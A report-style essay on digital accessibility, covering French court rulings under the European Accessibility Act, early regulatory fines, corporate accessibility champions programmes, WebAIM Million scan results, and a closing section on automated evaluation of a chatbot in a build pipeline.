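France already had a disability law from 2005, which it had extended in 2018 to private companies with a turnover above €250 million. When it wrote the EAA into its Consumer Code, it said the new article applied "without prejudice" to the older law. The Lille judge took this to mean that the €250 million threshold still decided who had to comply. The associations had sued Auchan's e-commerce subsidiary, which had a turnover of €144 million in 2024. Under the judge's reading, the subsidiary did not have to comply, although its turnover was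 72 times the EAA's €2 million limit.

The law firm BCLP's *L'accessibilité des sites internet en France, un cadre juridique encore flou* (2026) sets out several arguments that could have led the judge to the opposite result. The phrase "without prejudice" could mean that the 2005 law still governs the many online services the EAA doesn't cover. A newer law normally prevails over an older one, and a specific rule over a general one. The EU's Court of Justice also requires national judges to interpret their own law in line with a directive's purpose as far as possible. The last argument is the strongest, because under the Lille reading France has exempted a large group of companies that the EAA was meant to cover. The judge acknowledged a gap between the laws' aims and the access they guarantee, but did not think it justified setting the threshold aside.

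The associations appealed to the court in Douai two days later. *France's major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA* (Luken, 2026) quotes their leaders calling the ruling "manifestly erroneous". In mid-November, Wilson described the appeal as still undecided.

A court in Caen ruled against Carrefour on 4 June 2026. Carrefour accepted that the law applied to it, but argued that it already met 71% of the criteria in the RGAA, France's method for checking accessibility, up from about half that three years earlier, and that the court should consider only whether disabled people could use the service in practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the judge rejected both arguments and required an assessment of every criterion. A shopping site, the judge wrote, "cannot be merely a little accessible, it must be fully accessible". Much of the evidence came from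 Carrefour's own audit, whose findings included missing image descriptions, poor contrast and badly labelled links.

The court gave Carrefour six months to make its website and app fully accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day it was late. It also awarded the associations €10,000 in provisional damages. It refused to take the site and app offline in the meantime, because that would have shut out every other customer too.

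The percentages that French companies publish resemble the vendor's conformance report, in that the company hires the auditor and can choose between two figures. Silktide cites Picard, whose statement says the site meets 41% of the criteria but averages 57% conformance across its pages. Under the RGAA, anything below 100% is a failure, so 71% was not a pass. The Caen judge treated the audit as an admission of the remaining faults, so a buyer has good reason to ask for the full list of faults instead of the percentage.

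The Caen court's test is easy to apply but hard to meet. The court decided whether Carrefour had broken the law by checking its site against individual accessibility criteria, whereas the American court in the Domino's case asked whether blind customers could fully use the company's services and considered WCAG only as a remedy. Carrefour objected that its site changes every day, which makes it very difficult to keep the site fully conformant. Silktide cites a French survey that found only 3.4% of major companies' websites accessible in 2025. If nearly every large company is in breach, a careless company and one that has repaired most of its site are both breaking the law, and much depends on which companies the associations and regulators choose to pursue.

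The Caen ruling also doesn't settle the dispute in Lille. Silktide (2026) cites the lawyer Simon Parier, who points out that Carrefour exceeds €250 million and would have had to comply under either law. Carrefour reserved the right to appeal. Its six-month period ends in December 2026, and it says it plans to reach 100% by the end of the year. A court in Créteil was due to hear the case against E.Leclerc on 22 September.

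The penalty itself is unlikely to worry Carrefour, since a full year of delay would cost €182,500, roughly what the group takes in worldwide in a minute. Norway has been stricter with a public health portal, fining it 50,000 kroner (about €4,500) for every day that serious faults remained. According to UsableNet, that fine came under Norway's own equality law, not the EAA.

### The first fines

The Czech Republic imposed the first publicly reported fines under the EAA. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *Targeted inspections of online sales revealed deficiencies in eight out of ten* (2026) records six accessibility breaches in the first quarter of 2026, most of which led to an order to correct the fault. For the second quarter, the authority reported breaches in ten of 47 accessibility inspections (Česká obchodní inspekce, 2026). The authority picks shops it already suspects of breaking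 consumer law, so these numbers don't show how common breaches are overall.

Level Access reports that four of the companies received fines of €800 to €1,000. The authority's figures combine all penalties for breaches in online sales, so they don't confirm the amounts. The four had failed to publish an accessibility statement, a document explaining how a service meets the requirements. An inspector can check for a statement in a minute, whereas proving that a blind customer can't use a checkout takes time and skill. A company could avoid such a fine by publishing a statement without changing its website. Sweden's regulator also concentrated on administrative requirements and information for consumers in its first inspection of laptops and smartphones, according to the announcement quoted by LFLegal.

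Other regulators have preferred to negotiate. By June 2026 Austria had opened 84 proceedings without imposing a penalty. Italy gives companies a deadline for repairs before starting formal proceedings. *Accessibilité numérique* (Deboisière, 2026) reports that France's DGCCRF is checking shopping sites and expects its first results in early 2027. Germany's regulator started work in September 2025 and can act on complaints or automated website scans. Taylor Wessing reports that companies that reported their own faults to the regulator in 2025 are now receiving follow-up questions. This could discourage self-reporting, though the regulator says it takes cooperation into account.

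A period of advice is reasonable for a new law, especially while its technical standard is still changing, but it only works if companies expect penalties to follow. According to the Nordic group's notes from June, Denmark and Finland did not want to be the first to impose fines. In October a participant reported that a European bank had assessed the risk and decided to accept fines instead of working on accessibility. The account is second-hand and the bank is unnamed, but the decision makes sense when fines so far are around €1,000. It would make less sense if regulators imposed the maximum fines, which are up to €1 million in Spain and €900,000 or 1% of annual revenue in the Netherlands.

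The chance of an inspection is also small. A study for the Swedish law identified more than 7,700 e-commerce businesses that the law would affect. In March 2026, Sweden's regulator was supervising 39 shopping sites, or about one for every 200 of those businesses.

The EAA may have more effect through the contracts companies make with each other. In September 2026 Finland's regulator, Traficom, examined a shop that relied on an overlay and found faults that the overlay could not fix. It held that the shop remains responsible even when another company supplies part of the service. Such a shop has the same reason as a federal agency to ask for a conformance report before it buys a payment window, and a stronger reason to test the window itself, because the shop will be responsible for any faults. But this pressure will reach the supplier only if somebody inspects the payment page. Sweden's first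 review of online shops covered the home page, a product page and the search function, but not the payment page.

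## Accessibility champions and specialists inside companies

A court or a large customer can demand an accessible payment page, but someone inside the company has to find the faults, know how to fix them and get the fixes into the team's schedule. Large companies usually employ a few accessibility specialists for this. These companies also rely on champions, members of product teams who take on extra responsibility for accessibility.

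*How Accessibility Practitioners Promote the Creation of Accessible Products in Large Companies* (Azenkot, Hanley and Baker, 2021) reports interviews with 30 accessibility practitioners at 13 technology companies in 2018 and 2019. Seventeen belonged to a central accessibility team, six were specialists inside the team for one large product, and seven were champions whose main job was something else, such as design or programming.

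### Central teams and the definition of finished work

A central team decides what standard products must meet, tracks how far each product falls short and advises on repairs. One interviewee compared this to a company's security team. At another company, each specialist looked after particular engineering teams. The specialist read the teams' plans, commented on early designs and checked before release that the teams had delivered what they promised. On the bus company's ticket site, such a specialist could object to a mouse-only date picker while it was still a drawing.

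Some companies put the central team in their legal or compliance division, and others put it in design. One interviewee said these teams often start in engineering and move to design as the company gains experience, because designers make their decisions before anyone writes code.

Central teams are small, so they spend much of their time teaching. One interviewee had five fellow specialists and about 200 advocates around the company. Four interviewees described accessibility sessions for new employees, and one company gave all its new designers a week of training. Another interviewee liked first-day sessions because attendees couldn't later say "I didn't know." These sessions seemed particularly effective to Azenkot and colleagues, but their only evidence was the accounts of people whose job was to promote accessibility.

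A company can also make accessibility part of a team's "definition of done", the list of conditions that work must meet before the team considers it finished. If the list includes keyboard operation, a developer can't close a task if its date picker works only with a mouse. *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (Indika, Kazman and Peruma, 2026), which surveyed 110 app developers in 43 countries, recommends this practice.

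Many companies check accessibility only at the end, or not at all. For *Skill, Will, or Both?* (2025), Parthasarathy, Adler and colleagues surveyed 160 accessibility professionals, more than half of them at companies with over 1,000 employees. About 48% said a skilled specialist had to review each product before release, but 58% said their organisation left accessibility until the later stages of engineering and testing.

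Few developers test with disabled people. Indika and colleagues asked the 100 developers in their survey who had built accessibility features into mobile apps how they tested those features. Of these, 88 tested by hand, 46 used automated tools, 27 used a screen reader or other assistive technology, and 20 tested with disabled users. The paper gives the last figure as 9.8% of all the boxes ticked, which is about 20% of the developers.

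### What a BBC champion does

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has one of the better-documented champions networks. Welinske (2022) interviewed its manager, Charlie Turrell, in *Getting to a Point Where Everyone Is Talking About Accessibility*. The BBC had about 35,000 employees and 250 champions, most of them designers and developers, with a few lawyers and journalists. Turrell's own team had three people: Turrell, a trainer and a technical expert.

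A new champion starts with a 20-minute conversation about what they know and how they like to learn. Turrell then sends a few links and videos, and they talk again some weeks later. Champions only have to ask in meetings whether the team has thought about accessibility, and know where to find help. Turrell accepts champions who never do more than that. Others take courses or join the network's chat channels, where a developer can ask how to code a particular control and colleagues work out the answer.

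Turrell doesn't give a number of hours. *Building and Sustaining an Accessibility Champions Program* (2025), a handout from the Accessing Higher Ground conference, suggests two champions per department and about four hours a month, or roughly an hour a week. In that hour, a champion on the ticket site could ask at the planning meeting how a keyboard user will choose a date, then try one new page with the Tab key. Auditing the whole site would take far longer, and the handout warns companies not to treat champions as additional accessibility staff.

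Turrell doesn't say that champions can block a release, but they can point to the BBC's policies and charter. Turrell dislikes telling colleagues "It's a legal requirement" but values being able to. Turrell finds the work harder in the BBC's commercial businesses, where the rules offer less support, and sometimes argues there that accessible design saves money on redesigns and lawsuits. This is one manager's impression, but the comparison is useful because the same person brought the same enthusiasm to both settings.

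Compulsory training also supported the network. In 2018 a BBC specialist said in AbilityNet's *How to build accessibility into your organisation* that everyone in the user experience and design department had to take a full-day accessibility course. BBC staff could also spend a day learning about screen readers.

Turrell says the BBC used to deal with complaints, redesigns and audits, and now talks about accessibility constantly. In *How to build and grow your accessibility champions network*, Botterill (2020) reports that Turrell judges success by how little the public complains and how much staff discuss accessibility, with almost 300 people in the chat channel. But a busy channel only shows that employees are interested, and people who give up on a page don't always complain, so neither measure can replace testing the BBC's pages.

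### GitHub and the problem of the second month

GitHub, a service where developers store and share code, started its champions programme because it was assessing more of its products and finding more faults than its central team could handle. GitHub's *Empowering accessibility* (2024) describes a pilot with 17 engineers that grew to 52 champions in engineering, design and content. GitHub planned to pass 100 that year.

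The champions learned about WCAG, testing and assistive technology from videos, articles and exercises in their own time. They asked for more contact with each other, so GitHub added monthly meetings, live classes and "bug bashes", in which teams look for faults and work on them together. It also arranged discussions with disabled customers. GitHub advises other companies to measure the effect of such programmes, but its account gives only the number of champions, not how many faults they repaired or prevented.

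Keeping volunteers is harder than recruiting them. Christopher Patnoe of Google says in AbilityNet's *14 tips to build an accessibility champions network* that people are excited for about a month, and the work starts in the second or third month. Google gives its champions jujitsu-style belts, and Microsoft awards certificates and badges. Turrell considered levels but dropped the idea after discussing it with the champions, and warns that too much information too quickly can burn people out. At the software company Intuit, one employee who had joined knowing little about accessibility built a local network that 60% of the region's staff joined. Accessibility then became his full-time job, but the other members were still short of time for it.

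### How developers learn from each other

Developers who want help with accessibility mostly look outside their company. When Indika and colleagues asked developers where they went for help, 58 named Apple's or Google's documentation, 21 named articles and blogs, 13 named videos, and 11 named online forums or senior colleagues. Only eight named books, courses or conferences, and six named AI chatbots. Conference talks can still reach people indirectly. GitHub's article, for example, grew out of a talk at axe-con, an accessibility conference.

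Many organisations publish their guidelines and checklists for anyone to use. The BBC publishes guidelines for mobile apps, but only one of the 110 developers knew them, while 66 knew Android's, 62 knew Apple's and 19 knew WCAG. Apple and Google supply the tools that app developers already use, so their advice reaches many more developers than equally good advice on a broadcaster's website.

Developers who knew more guidelines also built more accessibility features, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would be a perfect match). Reading the guidelines may have caused some of this, but an employer that requires accessible apps would also give developers a reason to read the guidelines and build the features.

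Global Accessibility Awareness Day, held every May, gives companies an occasion for talks and competitions. In the survey by Parthasarathy and colleagues, 68% of the professionals said their organisation had no such event or other incentive for designers and engineers. About 53% said their employer offered neither time nor money for learning about accessibility, and did not encourage certificates such as the American government's Trusted Tester. The survey can't show whether awareness days or certificates lead to better products. Parthasarathy and colleagues note that the number of certified professionals has grown while the web's accessibility has improved little.

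Disabled engineers can show colleagues faults that a checklist would not reveal. *From Awareness to Action* (da Rocha, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied a Brazilian technology company where employees proposed 14 ways to use language models for accessibility. A blind woman who helped design one of the tools said that to find out what was in a picture on the screen, she had to take a screenshot, upload it, get a description, then go back and check. A sighted colleague, who sees the picture at once, may not know that these steps exist.

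da Rocha and colleagues conclude that useful ideas emerge particularly when disabled people lead the work. They studied proposals and a discussion among nine employees, five of them disabled, so they can't say whether the company's products improved. A deaf employee could not join the discussion because no sign language interpreter was available, and the researchers arranged a separate interview. A company that hopes to learn from its disabled staff has to make its own meetings accessible first.

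At Skyscanner, a travel search company, accessibility specialist Heather Hepburn instead asked colleagues to book a flight or find a hotel while simulating a disability. She told the panel Botterill reported on that her colleagues understood the difficulty within minutes. This may win support, but someone using a screen reader for the first time struggles even on a good site, so watching an experienced user is a better way to find out what is wrong with the site.

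### What practitioners say prompts the work and prevents it

Bi, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility in Software Practice*, interviewed 15 practitioners at Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Hengtian. They turned the answers into 44 statements, which 365 people in 26 countries scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average score |
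|---|---|
| Accessibility is a marketing strategy | 4.27 |
| Accessibility work requires specific knowledge | 4.25 |
| Accessibility requirements are not clearly documented | 4.07 |
| Accessibility lacks financial and organisational support | 4.02 |
| Accessibility is not a core requirement for the project | 4.00 |
| Supporting accessibility minimises legal risks | 3.38 |

The statement about marketing had the highest score of all 44, and the one about legal risks had the lowest. The low score for legal risks may be only weak evidence against lawsuits as a cause of change, because 177 respondents lived in China and only 105 in the United States, where most of the suits described earlier took place. The statement also didn't cover what had prompted the work, and a company may start a programme after a lawyer's letter that its developers never see. Every statement also scored above the neutral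 3, which suggests that respondents tended to agree with whatever they read.

Of the accessibility specialists whom Parthasarathy and colleagues surveyed, 69% chose lack of awareness as one of the main barriers, and 67% chose a lack of time because accessibility was a low priority. Another barrier, chosen by 53%, was unwillingness to act even when resources were available. Fewer chose a shortage of skilled people (47.5%) or budgets (46%). About 62% said that designers and engineers followed their advice only occasionally or rarely. Of the 148 specialists who gave training, 42% gave less than three hours a year.

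App developers complained more about their tools than specialists did. When Indika and colleagues asked them what made accessibility difficult, 17 answers mentioned the limits of programming frameworks, 16 mentioned technical problems and 14 mentioned deadlines, budgets or employers with little interest. Developers and specialists may simply notice different obstacles, since developers struggle with the framework every day while specialists have to persuade managers.

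Unclear ownership makes accessibility work easier to put off. Almost half of the specialists said disputes over who was accountable made it hard to start the work earlier. Turrell had met senior leaders who assumed somebody else would do it. The Scottish Government's *Roles and responsibilities in delivering an accessible product* gives each role its own duties to prevent this. The product owner, who decides what a team works on, has to include accessibility in the project from the start.

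The clearest evidence about what would change developers' behaviour comes from only ten of the 110 app developers, those who had never built accessibility features into a mobile app. Four said nobody had required it, and six said they would do it if it were a formal requirement. Disagreement with the aim seems less of a problem, since 71 of the 110 called accessibility very or extremely important. Yet only six said they tested for it at every stage of development.

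### Enthusiasm and formal authority

Supporters of champions networks often say that lasting change depends on culture. They can fairly argue that no company writes an accessibility rule until somebody there wants one. WebAIM similarly asks why training, hiring and purchasing systems left accessibility out. EDUCAUSE Review's *Adapting Technology and Building an Accessibility Community at the University of California* says the university's accessibility work began as a grassroots movement. The university now has an accessibility policy and includes accessibility in its contracts.

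Azenkot and colleagues cite earlier evidence for influences both inside and outside companies. A study of Austrian companies, based on interviews with managers and an examination of the companies' websites, found that a culture of social responsibility influenced accessibility. Vanderheiden, who co-chaired the WCAG group, and Tobias concluded from interviews and surveys that education and government regulation were the most effective influences from outside a company.

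Good values alone don't seem to be enough to make leaders prioritise accessibility. In the survey of specialists, 75% said their organisation's values matched the goals of accessibility, but 47% said its leaders ranked accessibility below other requirements. More than 80% of those who reported a strong match worked for companies that sell to other businesses, compared with 48% of the whole sample. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that such companies face strict legal requirements when they sell. If so, part of what employees describe as culture may come from their customers' purchasing rules. However, only about 34 people reported a strong match.

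The BBC's network continued after its manager was replaced. The new manager, Turrell, had less technical knowledge than the previous one but inherited the champions, the training and the BBC's policies. Turrell found the induction for new champions too complicated and simplified it. The central team may have shrunk from five people in 2018 to three in 2022, although the two counts may not cover the same staff.

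The Washington Times (2023) reports that Twitter had no accessibility team until 2020, when it released voice messages without captions for deaf users. The new team made the site work with screen readers and supported image descriptions and automatic captions, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Disabled people fear Twitter changes under Elon Musk leave them behind* (2022). On 4 November 2022, during the layoffs that followed Elon Musk's takeover, the team's engineering manager posted that it was "no longer" (quoted in Ouma).

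In a letter to Musk the following February, US senator Markey (2023) called the team's features essential for disabled users and wrote that removing the team had already had devastating consequences. The features had therefore outlasted the team by at least three months, but the specialists who would have repaired them after later site changes were gone.

The BBC had public obligations that a new manager could cite. Twitter was an online-only business based in California, where courts have held that the ADA doesn't cover such businesses, so its new owner may have seen little legal risk in closing the team. The comparison isn't a fair test of champions networks, though, because the BBC lost one manager, while Twitter laid off a large part of its workforce, which would have removed many champions too.

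Experienced organisers try to get formal support early. Hector Minto of Microsoft advises against starting a champions programme without a senior executive who will promote it and report on its progress. The programme loses that support when the executive leaves. Smashing Magazine's *Fostering An Accessibility Culture* (2025), a first-hand account of building a programme at a large organisation, recommends focusing on systems and processes to change people's habits. Hepburn, who in 2020 was the only person at Skyscanner with a permanent accessibility job, got the word "accessible" into the company's strategy. She expected this to help her push for training and build accessibility into lasting processes.

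## What a million home pages show about the result

Champions, lawsuits, purchasing rules and free checkers are worth copying only if disabled people end up with websites they can use. The WebAIM Million, a yearly automated scan of the home pages of a million popular websites, is one of the largest regular measurements of this. WebAIM ran the first scan in February 2019 and the eighth in February 2026.

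### How the scan works

WebAIM (2025) takes its sites from Tranco, a ranking that combines several lists of popular websites. It excludes pages that return an error or have fewer than ten elements (parts of a page such as images, links, buttons and containers). WebAIM's testing tool, WAVE, inspects each rendered page, as axe-core does. It counts an error only when a barrier notably affects users and very probably breaks a WCAG criterion at level A or AA.

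On the bus company's home page, WAVE would count a nameless button as one error and a pale caption as another. It would miss the payment window that traps a screen reader user, because it scans only the home page. Like other automated tests, it also misses many kinds of fault, so the share of pages that fully conform to WCAG must be lower than the share that pass the scan.

### Eight years of results

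In 2019, WAVE detected at least one WCAG failure on 97.8% of the home pages. The table gives the later results. Errors per 100 elements are calculated from the two preceding columns.

| Year | Pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 | 864 | 7.0 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
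| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

The share of failing pages fell slowly until 2025 and then returned to its 2024 level. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, suggests that a statistician would probably call the latest rise normal variation. Chance in which pages were chosen is unlikely to explain it, since 1.1 percentage points of a million pages is 11,000 pages. Changes in the list of sites or in the testing tool are more plausible. In 2024, WebAIM switched to the Tranco list and added tests to its WAVE tool, and it warned that this might explain part of the jump from 50 to 56.8 errors (WebAIM, 2024). A single year's change is therefore weak evidence, but over the whole seven years the share of failing pages fell by less than two percentage points.

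The pass rate also doesn't distinguish between a page with one error and a page with 200, because both fail. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of pages with five errors or fewer rose from 22.2% to 23.4%. WebAIM found that over several years the better pages had improved while the worst had deteriorated. Some teams seem to have learned to build accessible pages, but that doesn't help a customer who needs one of the worst sites.

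Six kinds of error make up 96% of the total, and they have been the same six throughout: low contrast, images without text alternatives, unlabelled form fields, empty links, empty buttons and a missing page language. The average page had 29.6 instances of low-contrast text in 2025 and, according to Wissiak, 34 in 2026. This increase accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.1 errors added per page over that period.

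Missing page language is the only error that has fallen substantially and stayed down, from 33.1% of pages in 2019 to 13.5% in 2026. A developer declares the language once, in the first tag of a page, so publishing software can add it by default to every site built with that software. Colours are harder to fix this way because designers choose new ones for each site. WebAIM's data can't confirm this explanation, but the explanation fits the earlier evidence that good defaults help developers who know nothing about accessibility.

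### Errors per page and errors per element

In the last two rows of the table, errors per page rose by 10% while errors per element fell, because pages grew faster than errors did. Pages averaged 51 errors over 1,257 elements in 2025, or about 4.1%, and 56.1 errors over 1,437 elements in 2026, or about 3.9%. At the 2025 rate, a page with 1,437 elements would have had about 58 errors.

Page size grew 14.3% from 2025 to 2026. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) and several other accounts give the one-year growth as 22.5%, but that is the growth since 2024.

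WebAIM considers errors per element an unreliable measure because many elements are plain containers that a user never notices. Suppose the bus company's home page has 1,000 elements and 50 errors, a rate of 5%. A redesign wraps the same content in 500 extra containers and adds ten nameless buttons. The rate falls to about 4%, although a blind passenger now faces ten more obstacles.

Errors per page is closer to what users experience, though it doesn't show whether an error blocks a purchase or sits in an unread footer. Errors per element gives some indication of developers' habits, but a fairer measure would count only elements that need a particular feature. For example, nearly all form fields need a label. In 2024, 35.5% of them lacked a proper one, compared with 34.2% in 2025 and about a third in 2026. Developers labelled a slightly larger share of their fields over that period, but the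 average page went from 6.2 fields to 6.9, so users still met about as many unlabelled ones.

In its 2026 conclusions, quoted in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), WebAIM names third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" as likely causes of the decline. The growth in page size is consistent with that explanation, but a scan can't show which pages were written with AI help, so it can't test whether AI contributed.

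### Government pages and online shops

In 2025, home pages on .gov, the domain for American government bodies, averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping sites averaged 71.2. This comparison exaggerates the difference between governments and shops, because the shopping category is worldwide. WebAIM's government category, which is also worldwide, averaged 37.2 errors, about half the figure for shops.

The gap narrowed in 2026. The government category rose to 42.4 errors, according to GPSJ's *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (2026), while shopping sites stayed almost unchanged from a year earlier, at 71 (Retail Focus, 2026).

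WebAIM's 2024 report credited regulation and support for the better results in government and education. American federal agencies have to follow Section 508, and .edu pages, mostly from American colleges, averaged only 23.6 errors in 2025. But most federal agencies say they don't consistently check what they buy, so purchasing rules probably don't explain the whole difference. Legal pressure in general explains the results even less well. Online retailers are frequent targets of American lawsuits, yet shopping had the worst average of the 29 categories in 2025. Home pages about personal finance averaged 37.7 errors, almost as few as government pages, although banks and lenders are mostly private businesses.

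Complexity may explain part of the gap. A shop's home page is full of product pictures, prices and special offers, and often carries code from advertisers. Pages that used the advertising network Criteo averaged 80.7 errors. WebAIM publishes the average number of elements for all pages but not for each category, so its reports can't be used to work out how much size matters. At the overall average of 4.1 errors per 100 elements, a shopping page would need about 1,750 elements to produce 71.2 errors, which is plausible. A .gov page would need only about 480 to produce 19.6. If .gov pages are larger than that, their developers also make fewer mistakes per element than average.

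Money could matter too. Pages built with Adobe Experience Manager, publishing software used mainly by large companies, averaged 30.7 errors. But a small town has less money than a national retailer, and a large company may spend its money on a more elaborate page.

These explanations overlap because a typical government page is legally required to be accessible, carries no advertising and has little to sell, so comparing averages can't separate them. The American rule for state and local governments could provide a better test, because governments serving at least 50,000 people have to comply a year before smaller ones. Cities just above and just below that line probably have similar budgets and websites. If the larger ones improved first, the legal duty would be the most likely reason.

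### The Web Almanac and comparisons between countries

A second large study, HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), uses a different tool and sample. It is a chapter of the yearly Web Almanac, covers about 17 million sites, and includes inner pages as well as home pages. It uses Google's Lighthouse, which runs axe-core's rules and scores each page out of 100. The median score rose from 83 in 2019 to 84 in 2024 and 85 in 2025.

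A Lighthouse score of 85 is compatible with a WebAIM failure rate of 95%, because Lighthouse gives a page credit for every rule it passes, while WebAIM's headline figure counts a page as failing if it has a single error. The studies broadly agree on particular faults. HTTP Archive found that only 31% of mobile sites met the contrast requirement, and WebAIM found no low-contrast text on 21% of home pages. HTTP Archive also found that 9% of individual buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages had no name.

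HTTP Archive calls the law the strongest driver of accessibility, because sites hosted in the United States scored highest and .gov and .edu led the ranking of domains. Hosting location is weak evidence because companies from many countries use American servers, which HTTP Archive acknowledges. The domain ranking doesn't clearly favour law either, since third place went to .ai, which many technology start-ups use and which carries no special legal duty. HTTP Archive also found no sharp improvement in Europe after the European Accessibility Act took effect in June 2025, though it was too early to expect much.

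Website builders such as Wix and Squarespace scored well above traditional publishing systems. Their customers include many small businesses with no developers, so money can't fully explain the difference. HTTP Archive suggests that their templates give users fewer chances to make mistakes. Simpler pages could also explain the higher scores.

The most direct attempt to compare countries is *Non-Western Perspectives on Web Inclusivity*, by Bhuiyan, Staicu and colleagues (2025). They ran Lighthouse on 10,000 popular sites from each of ten countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and concluded that strict accessibility laws are associated with better results. They cite India and Brazil as examples of countries with such laws, and say that stigma about disability holds accessibility back in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Vietnam.

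| Country | Violations per site | Sites with no critical violation for blind users |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3.88 | 43.6% |
| Nigeria | 3.90 | 53.6% |
| India | 4.40 | 40.7% |
| Brazil | 4.45 | 42.2% |
| Pakistan | 4.46 | 46.3% |
| Vietnam | 4.92 | 33.5% |
| Bangladesh | 5.48 | 31.5% |

Bangladesh and Vietnam fit the conclusion, but Pakistan doesn't. It had about as many violations as Brazil, and more of its sites than Brazil's or India's had no critical faults for blind users. Nigeria did best on that measure, though the study doesn't list it as having a strong law. The ranking also changes with the disability. Bangladesh was near the bottom for blind users but had the best result of the ten for people with low vision. The study covers ten countries that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of a law.

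A high automated score doesn't mean a site complies with the law, either. Dutch government sites scored 98 in earlier editions of the Almanac, though the 2024 sample had only 79 domains. The Dutch government's dashboard tracks almost 9,000 websites and apps, and HTTP Archive reports that 60% of them met the legal requirements.

### What users report

In July and August 2026, WebAIM asked screen reader users how web accessibility had changed over the previous year. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports that 32.2% thought the web had become more accessible, 22.9% thought it had become less so and 44.9% saw no change. WebAIM did not select the 1,780 respondents to represent all screen reader users.

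More respondents reported progress than decline, even though the scan a few months earlier had found more errors. They may have been thinking of different pages from the ones scanned, since people return to sites that work for them and rarely stop at the home page. More than half said they were more likely to use an app than a website for tasks such as banking and shopping. Their tools had also changed, with about 60% using AI to describe images, which can make up for a missing text alternative without anyone repairing the website. Even so, 84% thought better websites would help more than better assistive technology.

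In Bangladesh too, scan results differed from users' opinions. In *Beyond Checklist Compliance*, Era, Zaman and colleagues (2026) tested 207 government and private websites with three automated tools and found that neither group consistently did better. The 103 young adults they surveyed clearly preferred the private sites. They complained of crashes, interrupted transactions and online services that still required a trip to an office. The survey wasn't aimed at disabled people, so it is mainly evidence about usability, but a disabled customer has to complete the same transactions.

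Finishing a task isn't a complete measure either. One participant in a survey by Lancaster and Cutmore's company, which sells accessibility services, could often do what was needed "but only by taking on extra effort or workarounds".

### Adoption without improvement

Downloads of axe-core roughly tripled between December 2023 and July 2025, but the share of home pages with detected failures was 95.9% in both February 2024 and February 2026. Nobody could have predicted the failure rate from the number of downloads. The tool may still have helped. Pages grew by 22.5% over those two years while errors per page fell slightly, from 56.8 to 56.1, and without automated checks errors per page might have risen.

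Newer tools show a similar gap. Digiworld's *Enhancing digital accessibility through AI* (2026) summarises a survey by the testing company Applause, in which 78% of organisations said they used AI to improve accessibility. Yet 56% of people who use assistive technology said they had consistently encountered inaccessible applications since the start of the year. The figures are more encouraging for sites that use Wagtail, a publishing system with a built-in accessibility checker. The share of their home pages with no detected issues rose from 5.06% in 2025 to 6.16% in 2026 (Wagtail, 2026), though about 94% still had a fault that software could find.

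Scan results also become less trustworthy once people have a reason to improve them. HTTP Archive cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. As a crude example, some overlays manipulate WAVE's results, so WebAIM disabled them before its 2024 scan.

A company has to measure separately whether its teams have adopted a tool and whether its users are better off. The bus company could record how many of its releases went through a compulsory accessibility test and how many faults a scan found on the live site. It couldn't tell from either number whether a blind passenger can buy a ticket. To find out, it would have to ask blind passengers to try, before it introduced the test and again a year later.

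## Automated safety tests in AI development

The bus company can test its chatbot in the same pipeline that checks its ticket site for buttons without accessible names, but passing the chatbot tests is much weaker evidence than passing the button check.

### One edit to a system prompt

The product manager's edit to the system prompt lets the chatbot help passengers with whatever they ask, not just tickets. The company keeps the prompt in a file beside its source code, so the edit goes through the pipeline like any other change. Rubinlake's *LLM Evals as CI*, a consultancy's guide, recommends handling prompts, new model versions and changes to an agent's tools this way. It reports that OpenAI also advises developers to run evaluations on every change.

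The pipeline starts a copy of the chatbot with the new prompt and a simulated refund tool, and runs it through 60 test conversations. In one, a passenger asks about a missed connection, and in another, someone asks for a stranger's booking details. Each conversation runs five times because the model's replies vary. If the chatbot gets a particular question wrong one time in five, a single run misses the fault 80% of the time, and five runs miss it about 33% of the time.

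A grader then scores the 300 results. Ordinary code can do part of the grading, such as comparing a refund amount with the fare rules or searching the tool-call record for a refund that nobody approved. Code can't easily decide whether a reply is misleading, so teams often give that job to a second language model, with written instructions that describe a good answer. Finally, the pipeline compares the scores with thresholds. The company might require 95% of replies to be acceptable and allow none that reveal another passenger's details.

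Somebody has to choose the 95% threshold, and luck affects whether a chatbot meets it. If the runs are independent, a chatbot whose replies are acceptable 94% of the time would still pass more than a quarter of the time, and one with 96% acceptable replies would fail about 15% of the time. Luck played no part in the contrast test, where #777777 on white failed on every run once W3C had ruled out rounding. More runs reduce the role of luck but cost money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

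### Open tools and the evidence on who uses them

AISI also released Inspect, a free framework for evaluating language models, in April 2024. Inspect supports multi-turn conversations, tool use and grading by a model. In November 2024, AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

promptfoo is closer to what the bus company needs. ecosyste.ms' *llm evaluation*, an index of open-source software, describes it as a tool for testing prompts and agents, with simple configuration files, red-teaming and support for build pipelines. Another tool, DeepEval, lets developers write evaluations in the style of ordinary software tests. *Atlas expedition* (2026), a survey on a personal website, says that OpenAI acquired promptfoo in March 2026. A model developer would then own a tool that its customers use to test its models. The survey lists promptfoo under a permissive open-source licence, so others could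 continue from a copy if they came to distrust the owner.

Interest in these tools has grown quickly. GitHub stars for promptfoo rose from 6,241 in April 2025 to about 22,000 in June 2026. But a star is only a bookmark, so it is even weaker evidence of use than a download of axe-core.

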